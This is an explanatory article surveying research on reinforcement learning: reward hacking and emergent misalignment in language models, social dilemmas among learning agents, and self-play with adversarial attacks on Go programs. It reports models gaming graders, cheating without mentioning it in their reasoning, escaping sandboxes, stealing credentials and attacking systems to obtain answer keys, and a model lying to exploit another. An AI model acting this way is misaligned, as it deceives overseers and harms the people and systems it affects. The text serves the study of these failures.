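The researchers also used documents about coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. The model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers as training went on, averaged over 14 coding evaluations. When the documents set users against developers and left out the grader, the results changed comparatively little during training, so it is unlikely that the later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents.

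This is the most direct evidence that RL can teach a language model to pursue a high score. However, the trend was uneven across the evaluations. The checkpoints also came from a run aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

### What one learned cheat does elsewhere

The boat's circling affected nothing outside CoastRunners, but a language model that learns to cheat on one kind of task may also behave differently on others. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on the company's own coding tasks later misbehaved in unrelated tests. The researchers first told the models about possible cheats, either in the prompt or through additional training documents, and then trained them by RL on tasks where the cheats worked. Training on the documents alone did not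 increase misbehaviour.

Outsiders couldn't repeat this exactly, because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights or its training tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom at AISI rebuilt the experiment in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, using four open models and programming-contest problems. To get consistent cheating, they had to choose problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve only about 5 per cent of them. When the prompt described the cheats and told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most settings. Two of the four did when only the training documents described the cheats.

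Misbehaviour beyond cheating varied widely between tests. One of the worst models misbehaved 12.8 per cent of the time on average across six tests, but its rate was 65 per cent on a test of willingness to frame a colleague and below 6 per cent on each of the others. In two of the four models, the documents alone increased misbehaviour before any RL, unlike in Anthropic's experiment. The replication therefore confirms that models readily learn to cheat, but only partially supports the claim that learning to cheat makes them misbehave more generally.

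In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were open to cheating. They consider this a plausible stand-in for a real training run at a company that made little effort to prevent cheating. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The checkpoint it started from never carried out an unauthorised attack.

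But the model appeared aligned in tests that had no obvious grader, or where misconduct would not earn a high score. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. It seems to have learned to do almost anything for a high score on the task in front of it, which is narrower than general malice. Similarly, the CoinRun agent appeared to behave as intended whenever the coin was at the end of the level.

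The comparison with the starting checkpoint doesn't separate the effect of cheating from the effect of more RL. Golechha and colleagues therefore trained control models with the same RL but with the cheats disabled. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model that learned to cheat still behaved significantly worse than its control. The difference was less clear for the smaller Olmo model, because its control had also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour.

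### Reasoning about the grader

The causes of reward hacking have changed little since 2016. A program rewards an outcome without checking how the agent reached it, and its designers have overlooked an easier way to get there. The 2016 boat-racing agent repeated movements that had earned points, with no concept of a scorer. A language model, however, has been trained on text about tests, graders and cheating, so it can infer what the scorer probably checks, even on a task it has never seen. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this as a strategy that transfers between tasks, in which the model treats the evaluator as separate from the task.

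The model can also be wrong about what the grader checks. In the July incident, most of OpenAI's agents already had the correct answer but believed the grader would check how they had found it. Many kept attacking Hugging Face for that reason, although the grader did not check this.

People can sometimes read this reasoning, which they could never do with a game agent. OpenAI found that its models were very explicit about their attempts to deceive automated graders. In AISI's tests, though, models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and when asked afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong in less than half of cases. In Højmark and colleagues' tests for reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent.

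Golechha and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty during training made a model's reasoning less honest. Their 32-billion-parameter Olmo model usually wrote about the cheat it was using when trained without the penalty, but with the penalty it more often cheated while writing as though it were solving the problem properly. This may be because the penalty applies to every token, so a long piece of reasoning that differs from what the reference model would write accumulates a large penalty, while the cheat itself may take only a few tokens.

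### Fixing the faults as they appear

The boat race would have been easy to repair, and developers do repair their training tasks. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. It is also adding graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task and stopping. The model's setting also makes a large difference. When OpenAI ran the security test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. On this view, cheating is an ordinary engineering fault that companies have a strong commercial reason to fix, because customers don't want faked results.

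Scale is part of the difficulty. If a training run has 100,000 tasks, 1 per cent of them contain a loophole, and reviewers repair 95 per cent of those, 50 flawed tasks remain. If the model attempts each task 1,000 times, it has 50,000 chances to find a cheat and be rewarded for it. Better models also find loopholes that reviewers didn't know existed, as OpenAI's agent did with the testing tool. Anthropic says reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

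Patching may also fail to remove cheating that reviewers can't detect. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse misbehavior. A later model with far fewer visible faults could worry METR more, because it might have learned to evade detection.

Repairing a task so that it can't be cheated may not change the model's goal either. The CoinRun fix worked because the researchers could move the coin away from the end of the level. In RL, the reward is the grader's verdict, so training can't separate reward from verdict in the same way. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model seeking the grader's approval will do just as well on a sound task as a model that wants what its developers want. Repairs remove opportunities to cheat, but they may not give the model any reason to behave when it thinks nobody is grading it.

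Developers of language models have a remedy that was not available for the boat, called *inoculation prompting*. During training, they tell the model that the shortcut is acceptable, so taking it is no longer disobedient. The insecure-code experiments support the idea, since training on the same code did not make a model malicious when the user had asked for insecure code. Højmark and colleagues describe the method as a partial fix that can still have unwanted effects elsewhere.

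METR wants outside researchers to trace serious incidents to their causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR would give them access to the models and training data, and also favours experiments that remove parts of the data to find out what each contributed. If a company retrained a model without the flawed tasks and the misconduct disappeared, that would be strong evidence for patching. If the misconduct remained, developers would have to look for its source in the rest of the training.

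## Cooperation and defection when several agents learn at once

The two companies whose agents overload a shared database are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, the best-known social dilemma. Researchers have trained both small networks and language models on this game using much the same method, so it is the most direct test of whether a result from the older research carries over.

### Why independent learners defect

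In the version used for language models, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

Suppose one player cooperates with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$. The first player's expected payoff is

$$U = 3pq + 0\cdot p(1-q) + 5(1-p)q + (1-p)(1-q) = 1 + 4q - p - pq$$

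and its gradient in the player's own probability of cooperating is

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial p} = -1 - q$$

This is negative for every $q$, so a simple learner drifts towards defection whatever the other player does. A more cooperative partner makes the drift stronger because exploiting it gains more. If the two players changed their probabilities together, with $p = q$, each would get $1 + 3p - p^2$, which rises steadily to 3 as they cooperate more. Independent learners don't reach this outcome because each treats the other's behaviour as fixed.

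Starting from a cooperative policy slows the drift towards defection but doesn't change where it ends. If a single weight $\theta$ sets a player's probability of cooperating through the logistic function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the gradient in $\theta$ is $-(1+q)\,p(1-p)$, where $q$ is the other player's probability of cooperating. When both players cooperate 99 per cent of the time, the gradient is about 19 times weaker than when both cooperate half the time, but it is still negative.

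Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile. A player using *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Defecting against it for one round gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, so cooperating is better for any player who values the next round at more than two-thirds of the current one. But learners that start from random weights don't begin with tit-for-tat. While neither player's choices depend much on the past, the one-round gradient still applies, and both may learn to defect before either learns to reciprocate.

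### What small networks learned

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested agents that learned to estimate the long-run value of each action. All of them learned to play optimally against a fixed tit-for-tat player. They had more trouble against another learner, whose behaviour kept changing, although longer memory and longer exploration helped. Sandholm and Crites did not report that simple learners always end up defecting, though later papers often cite their work for that claim.

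Defection is less automatic when agents must also learn how to defect. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of agents in two simulated worlds. In Gathering, the agents collected apples and could fire a beam that temporarily removed a rival. They earned nothing for firing, but an agent left alone could take all the apples. Agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce and much less when they were plentiful. In Wolfpack, two wolves chased prey and earned more if both were nearby when it was caught.

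Larger networks defected more in Gathering but less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that the larger networks were better at the harder skill in each game. Defecting is harder in Gathering, where it means aiming at a moving rival rather than picking apples, and cooperating is harder in Wolfpack, where it means hunting together rather than alone. Language models can already cooperate or defect in most simple games, so the difficulty of learning to defect probably does little to keep them from defecting.

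### Taking the other player's learning into account

If independent learners defect because each treats the other as fixed, one remedy is to drop that assumption. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that does this, called LOLA. LOLA started *opponent shaping*, in which an agent takes into account how its actions change what the others learn.

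An ordinary learner improves its expected reward $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ given the other player's current weights $\theta_2$. A LOLA learner instead improves the reward it would get after the other player had taken one ordinary learning step of size $\eta$. To a first approximation, the update becomes

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \alpha\Bigl[\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2\Bigr]$$

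The first term is the usual gradient. In the second, $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$ measures how the other player's weights affect the agent's reward, and $\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$ measures how the agent's own weights affect the direction in which the other player learns.

This doesn't help in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating more only increases the other player's incentive to defect. The extra term is $-\eta(4-p)$, which pushes the agent further towards defection. In the repeated game it does help, because the agent can make its cooperation depend on the other player's last move. The other player then learns that cooperating brings cooperation in return.

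Foerster and colleagues ran the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs that gave each player −1 a round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. With exact gradients, ordinary learners averaged −1.98 a round and learners using LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) averaged −1.06. The LOLA learners' play was consistent with tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for the ordinary learners. In the Coin Game, where a player loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour, about 80 per cent of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour. This fell to around 60 per cent when they estimated the other agent's policy from its behaviour instead of reading its weights.

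The computation and memory that LOLA needs are a serious obstacle for language models. The matrix $\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$ has an entry for every pair of weights, one from each network, so two models with seven billion weights each give about 49 billion billion entries. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, call LOLA impractical for language models because its computational demands grow with the square of the number of weights. Foerster and colleagues said that their sampled version scales to large networks, and a program can avoid storing the whole matrix by multiplying its factors in a convenient order. The program would still need the other model's weights or a good estimate of them, which a competing company is unlikely to provide.

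LOLA also assumes that the other player is an ordinary learner, one that does not try to shape its opponent's learning. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is false when two LOLA agents play each other, because each tries to shape the other's learning.

### The same experiment on language models

Piche and colleagues tested whether the human-like norms that a language model starts with protect it when it learns by RL alongside another agent. They trained open Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with roughly four to eight billion weights by having each model play against itself, using a version of GRPO that rewarded each player only for its own payoff.

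They used three games, each lasting ten rounds:

- **The repeated prisoner's dilemma.** The researchers called the actions A and B and didn't name the game, so that a model couldn't simply recall what it had read about it.
- **Split No-Comm.** Two players divide hats, books and balls, each worth 1 or 10 per item to a given player. Both know all the values, and each says how much it wants. If the claims exceed the supply, the players share the items in proportion to their claims.
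- **Trust-and-Split.** Each player gets a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. The ten coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The players exchange one message each, then make their claims. Both hands and claims become public before the next round.

In Trust-and-Split, the best joint strategy is to tell the truth and give every coin to the winning hand, which produces 100 points a round, or 50 per player on average. If both players claim everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. The player with the losing hand gains 5 points by claiming coins, but reduces the other player's score by 50.

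Every model became greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models' payoffs began above the level for mutual defection and gradually fell to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before collapsing into it, while Llama and Gemma started badly and moved directly to greedy play. This outcome is what we would expect from the gradient, and training the models on human text first did not prevent it.

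The trained players in Trust-and-Split still told the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins. Once both players claim everything regardless of what they hear, neither gains anything by lying, so training does not discourage honesty.

Lying did help in another experiment, in which Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with seven billion weights against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one, sometimes by writing that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore have the coins. GPT-OSS-120B used its reasoning on the arithmetic of the split and accepted the false claim. A single run against OpenAI's GPT-5 nano gave a similar result. Both targets were set to low reasoning effort and could not learn from being cheated, so these results don't show how well a more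 careful opponent would resist.

The training in these experiments did very little to keep the agents close to their human starting point. Piche and colleagues list a KL penalty of zero for the prisoner's dilemma and a weight of only 0.001 for the other two games. A stronger penalty could make a large difference. Suppose two players face a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and their reference policy defects 1 per cent of the time. Under the KL formula, they would settle at defecting about 6.5 per cent of the time with $\beta = 1$, 25 per cent with $\beta = 0.5$ and 99.6 per cent with $\beta = 0.1$. AlphaStar, too, benefited much more from human data when a penalty kept it close to human play. The experiments show that a cooperative start doesn't survive this kind of training without a strong penalty, but they don't show how much cooperation a strong penalty could preserve.

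### How Advantage Alignment teaches reciprocity

Piche and colleagues also trained agents with Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping that takes less computation. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) had developed it on small networks in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. They assume that each player tries to maximise its own reward and is more likely to choose actions with a higher value for itself. An agent can then encourage the other player to make moves that benefit the agent by making sure that the other player does well after making them.

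In practice, this changes only one number in the policy gradient. The agent's advantage at round $t$, written $A^1_t$, becomes

$$A^{*}_t = A^1_t + \lambda\gamma\Bigl(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\Bigr)A^2_t$$

The sum covers the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, with more weight on recent ones, so it is positive if the game has been going better than expected. $A^2_t$ is the other player's advantage in the current round. The discount $\gamma$ is just below 1, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra term.

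Take $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1$, and suppose that cooperating in round 3 lowers the agent's return by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. If the agent's advantages in the first two rounds were both +1, their discounted sum is 0.81 + 0.9 = 1.71. The total for cooperation is then −1 + 0.9 × 1.71 × 2, or about +2.1, so training makes cooperation more likely despite the agent's immediate loss. If the earlier advantages were both −1, the total is about −4.1.

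| Earlier rounds | Action in round 3 | Own advantage | Other player's advantage | Total | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Cooperate | −1 | +2 | +2.1 | More likely |
| Good | Defect | +1 | −2 | −2.1 | Less likely |
| Bad | Cooperate | −1 | +2 | −4.1 | Less likely |
| Bad | Defect | +1 | −2 | +4.1 | More likely |

The agent learns to repay good treatment and punish bad treatment, much like tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA contains a similar product of the two players' advantages, under some technical conditions. Advantage Alignment gets that product without differentiating through the other player's learning. Duque and colleagues also prove that the extra term vanishes when the players are already at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its policy alone. Mutual defection is such an equilibrium, so the method won't move two players away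 from it once they have fully settled there.

To make the method work on language models, Piche and colleagues let agents play half their games against earlier versions of themselves. They also estimated advantages by comparing several games with the same random deals. They then trained the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model eight times on each game.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to cooperate with each other and with a player that always cooperated. Against a player that always defected, they lost the first round and then defected too. Their average scores in Trust-and-Split were as follows, where "greedy" means an agent trained by ordinary RL on its own payoff.

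| Training | Score against a copy trained the same way | Score against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL on own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| RL on both players' summed payoff | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Advantage Alignment agents gave up some of the gains from cooperation but lost little to a greedy opponent. A new agent trained to score as highly as it could against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the other two games.

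The method is still fragile. About two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. When the researchers tried the same settings on Olmo 3, another open model with seven billion weights, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. Setting $\lambda$ too high led agents to exploit a loophole by making their own advantages negative, which increased the product in the extra term. The agents also exploited players that cooperated unconditionally, scoring 44.9 against 37.1 in Trust-and-Split. Although a trained agent needs no special information when it plays, training requires access to the other player's rewards, which separate companies may not want to share.

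### Sharing the reward

A simpler remedy is to pay agents for each other's success. In OpenAI Five, each hero's final reward was

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho$$

where $\rho_i$ is what the hero earned itself, $\bar\rho$ is the team's average, and $\tau$ is a setting that Berner and colleagues called *team spirit*. At 0, every hero plays for itself, and at 1, the five share everything equally. They ultimately wanted a value of 1, but began at 0.3 so that each hero got clearer feedback on its own fighting skills, and raised it during training.

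Applied to the prisoner's dilemma, this rule changes the gradient from $-1-q$ to

$$-1-q+\tfrac{5}{2}\tau$$

An agent gets more reward from cooperating than from defecting if $\tau$ is above 0.4 and the other player always defects, or if $\tau$ is above 0.8 and the other player always cooperates. Sharing a small part of the reward may therefore have no effect on the strategies the agents finally learn.

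The summed-payoff agents in Trust-and-Split, which had the equivalent of full team spirit, cooperated almost perfectly with each other but did very badly against a greedy agent. An agent trained to maximise the total payoff has little reason to punish one that takes too much, since punishment lowers the total in the short run and its training partners never needed punishing.

Sharing rewards suits a company that trains a team of its own agents and controls who they work with, but it doesn't solve the problem between companies.

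### Do finished models cooperate?

The training experiments used small models, but researchers have also tested larger finished models in social dilemmas. Like other comparisons of finished models, these tests can't isolate the effect of RL.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven copies of a model play a public-goods game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. In a group of seven, a contributed token returns only about 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it, although the group gains overall. Agents could also join a group whose members could reward or punish each other.

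The four conventional models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, almost never free-rode, which the researchers defined as contributing five tokens or fewer. OpenAI's reasoning models, which had been through more RL, varied widely. o1-mini free-rode in 69 per cent of its choices and o1-preview in 51 per cent, and o1-mini sometimes wrote that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff. o3-mini free-rode in 7 per cent of its choices at low reasoning effort, none at medium and 30 per cent at high. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run. Some reasoning models clearly free-ride, but the results don't show that more reasoning always makes a model more selfish.

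Newer models also differ from each other. In Malenfant (2026), *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, an agent can collect a small reward for its own work or pay to look for a hidden danger to another agent. In one version, helping guarantees that the team succeeds, but it benefits the helper only if the helper's share of the team's reward exceeds 0.35 plus the cost of looking. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was just below that threshold and always helped when it was just above. Anthropic's Fable 5 helped in 98 per cent of the cases where helping lowered its own payoff, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46 per cent. Both Anthropic models understood the payoffs perfectly when asked, and their explanations sometimes mentioned protecting the other agent.

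So strong models trained with a lot of RL don't all become selfish. Sol's behaviour may not be selfish, since an agent faithfully pursuing the payoff its user assigned would make the same choices. Fable's generosity depended on the set-up. When copies of the model had to complete the whole task themselves, they looked for the danger in 56 per cent of cases when looking cost nothing, and never when the cost reached 0.40.

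Models may also cooperate merely out of habit. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five production models in a game where six players contribute to a fund over ten rounds. If the fund falls short of its target, there is some chance that everyone loses their savings. Four models contributed about an equal share of the target at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed at zero risk, when giving helped nobody. After the researchers told the models that only their own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave almost nothing at zero risk.

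Agents that habitually split costs equally do well together, but they can fail in mixed groups. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target. When Qwen3-235B, which usually gave nothing in the last round, replaced one of the six, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

Huynh and colleagues then simulated agents copying whichever models earned more. This favoured the model that gave least in a population of six, but favoured Gemini in a population of 30 when the risk was moderate or high. Competition among agents can therefore spread either model's behaviour without any further RL, depending on which agents interact.

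### What a stronger test would need

An obvious objection to the training results is that they come from two-player toy games and small models. The researchers rewarded each agent only for its own payoff, in games that reward greed, and almost removed the pressure towards human behaviour. Mathematically, this setup nearly guarantees the result. No company has an evident reason to train its assistant this way, and ordinary training also includes preference data and tasks that require consideration for others.

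Social dilemmas also occur outside the laboratory. Piche and colleagues mention crawlers that collected training data from small code-hosting sites and, by all downloading at once, knocked some of them offline. The crawlers' owners had built them to download, so the behavior wasn't learned. Training agents to negotiate or trade would be closer to the experiment, since a natural reward is the money each agent makes for its owner.

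Having only two players may also make the remedy look better than it is. An agent that stops cooperating with one other player punishes only the player who cheated, but in a group of seven sharing a common pot, it also punishes the five who did nothing wrong. Duque and colleagues trained small networks with Advantage Alignment on a many-player harvesting game from Melting Pot, a collection of simulated social worlds. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the update for any number of agents, with the extra term summed over all the other agents. Neither result covers language models in large groups.

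A stronger test would train a much larger model alongside several agents with different owners and rewards, and mix these games with the tasks that companies normally use in training. Researchers would repeat the training with different KL penalties and compare the results with those of a model that had the same amount of RL but always worked alone. That comparison would separate the effect of other learners from the effect of RL in general. They would then test the model in unfamiliar games and with unfamiliar partners to see whether it had learned to be greedy everywhere or only in situations where greed had been rewarded.

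The test would also have to check how a group succeeded. In one of Malenfant's experiments, automatically rewriting the instructions raised the team success rate of the model Muse Spark 1.1 from 22 to 100 per cent, but its agents almost stopped looking for dangers on each other's behalf. They had learned that the most attractive option was always the dangerous one. When Malenfant made the least attractive option dangerous instead, their success rate fell to zero.

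## Self-play and league training, from StarCraft to language models

The Advantage Alignment agents play earlier versions of themselves, a practice that comes from game agents. Self-play made game agents very strong but did much less to make them hard to exploit.

### Going in circles

Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by training only against the latest version of itself. If the first version always plays rock, the second learns to play paper, the third learns scissors, and the fourth goes back to rock. Each version beats the previous one in every game, so the agent would appear to improve steadily in the training records, even though the fourth version is identical to the first.

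*Fictitious self-play* avoids this by training each new version against all the earlier ones in equal proportion. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, then against a history of one rock and one paper, paper scores 1/2 on average and scissors scores 0, so the agent plays paper again. Once the history contains one rock and three papers, scissors scores 1/2 and paper 1/4, so the agent switches to scissors. The agent keeps switching, but each switch takes longer because each new version is a smaller part of the history. The shares of rock, paper and scissors in the history each approach a third, and no opponent can beat that mixture on average.

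The same method provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game if each new version is the best possible reply to the earlier ones. A neural network in a complicated game rarely is. The proof also applies to the mixture of all versions, while developers usually release only the last one.

Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing AlphaStar's opponents in the same reduced set-up they used to measure the value of human data. They measured forgetting by the agent's lowest win rate against any earlier version, averaged over training.

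| Opponents during training | Rating | Win rate against the most difficult earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All earlier versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Earlier versions, weighted by difficulty | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest version, half weighted | 1,540 | 71% |

Pure self-play produced a strong agent that still lost more than half its games against at least one earlier version of itself. Fictitious self-play prevented most of this forgetting, but the agent learned slowly because it wasted many games on opponents it already beat nearly every time. Training against a mix of the latest version and difficult older ones gave the best results for both strength and performance against earlier versions.

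### AlphaStar's league

For the full system, DeepMind regularly froze copies of the agents and added the copies to the league as permanent opponents. The league had three kinds of agent:

- **Main agents**, one for each race, were the ones DeepMind meant to keep. They played 35 per cent of their games against the latest main agents and 50 per cent against frozen copies from the whole league. The other 15 per cent were against past exploiters and older main agents that they could no longer beat.
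- **Main exploiters** trained to beat the current main agents. While an exploiter was winning less than 20 per cent of its games, it spent half its time on easier, earlier versions. When it could beat all three main agents more than 70 per cent of the time, or its time ran out, DeepMind froze a copy and reset the exploiter to the imitation-trained network.
- **League exploiters** trained against frozen copies of every kind of agent, to find strategies that nobody in the league could handle. Each time one of them added a copy to the league, it had a 25 per cent chance of a reset.

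An exploiter was useful even if it had only one trick that beat the main agents, because they would then face that trick repeatedly until they learned to counter it. Resetting the exploiters made them more likely to find a different trick next time.

To choose among frozen opponents, DeepMind gave the difficult ones more games. If an agent beats opponent $B$ with probability $x_B$, it plays $B$ in a share of its games equal to

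$$\frac{(1-x_B)^p}{\sum_C (1-x_C)^p}$$

where the sum covers all the available opponents and $p$ sets how strongly the choice favours difficult ones. Take $p = 2$ and three opponents that the agent beats 90, 50 and 20 per cent of the time. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. DeepMind used another weighting, $x(1-x)$, for main exploiters and for main agents that were struggling, so that they mostly met opponents near their own level.

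| Agent's win rate | Share of games under $(1-x)^2$ | Share of games under $x(1-x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 71% | 32% |

The weighting matters most for rare weaknesses. Suppose a league has 100 frozen opponents, and the agent beats 99 of them 90 per cent of the time but always loses to the last. If opponents were chosen evenly, the agent would meet the last one in only 1 per cent of its games, and those losses would have little effect on its training. Under the squared weighting, it meets that opponent in about half its games.

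In the reduced set-up, a league of main agents alone reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. DeepMind also compared whole leagues using the best mixture of agents from each, which better measures how exploitable a league is. The scores were 6, 35 and 62 per cent, in the same order, so adding exploiters improved robustness more than the ratings alone suggest.

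In the full run, which created almost 900 players, the main exploiters did worse over time, probably because the main agents had fewer weaknesses left to find. The main agents also beat a growing share of 17 opponents that had learned particular human strategies outside the league. But every exploiter started from human play and was penalized for moving away from it, so the exploiters were more likely to find tricks a human might try than very strange ones.

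### Beating superhuman Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by self-play. They trained an *adversarial policy*, an agent that learns only to beat one particular opponent. It could practise without limit against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it improved. It could predict KataGo's replies by querying its network, but could not see the network's weights.

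The first attacker exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and trained the attacker again.

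The new attacker led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won 97 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo used ten million steps per move, it still lost 72 per cent of games. Training the attacker took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

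The attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats amateurs. This is another rock-paper-scissors cycle. Other researchers had argued that such cycles become rarer as players get stronger, but this one includes KataGo, which is about as strong as players get. The attack also works on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts have learned to carry it out unaided.

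Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had already begun to start a small share of its self-play games, initially 0.08 per cent, from positions that contain the ring. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds of training in which an attacker learned to beat the program and the program then learned to beat the attacker. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a transformer, the type that language models use. They then trained a new attacker against each of the three finished programs.

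| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Win rate against very heavy search (65,536 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions | 92% | 56%, against a later version of KataGo |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 90% | 42% |
| Transformer network | – | 78% |

The defences worked against the attacks they were built for. After practising from ring positions, KataGo never lost to the original attacker, and the program that went through nine rounds lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had already faced. But new attackers usually found another version of the ring, of a different size or with different stones inside. The programs apparently learned each version as a separate case, although people find them about equally easy to defend against. One attacker also found a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not legally take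 one back.

The defences did make attacks take more computation. One attacker trained from an early starting point beat the nine-round program in 81 per cent of games at 512 steps of search but only 4 per cent at 4,096. During the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think a Go program might become fully robust if researchers could generate a large enough variety of attacks with little computation.

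They suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because an opponent that is equally strong and chooses moves in the same way gives the program little incentive to explore strange positions. The transformer result supports this by making the type of network a less likely explanation. Networks that combine the two designs may help a little. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests one against the ring attacker, and Tseng and colleagues describe an earlier version as more robust but still vulnerable.

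League training might work better than the nine rounds did. Each of the nine attackers built on the previous one, so all of them used some form of the ring, whereas DeepMind repeatedly reset its exploiters. Tseng and colleagues list training with populations of agents as a promising approach, but did not test it in Go.

### Language models that play games

Self-play could give language models an endless supply of practice without human-written problems. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a single model play both sides of three text games: noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a very small form of poker), and a simple negotiation. The model earned 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. They then tested it on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning unrelated to the games.

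When a model plays both sides of noughts and crosses, the side that moves first is more likely to win. A policy gradient with one average return for both sides would give the first player credit for moving first. Liu, Yu and colleagues therefore kept separate running averages for the first and second player in each game. If the first player's average return is 0.4, a win has an advantage of 0.6 and a loss has an advantage of −1.4. Without separate averages, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its benchmark scores fell.

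For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The table gives average benchmark scores.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

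The gains are large for base models but small for the two models that had already been post-trained. This fits the view that RL mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, since base models have more of that improvement left to make. Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4, so the other two games added only about a point.

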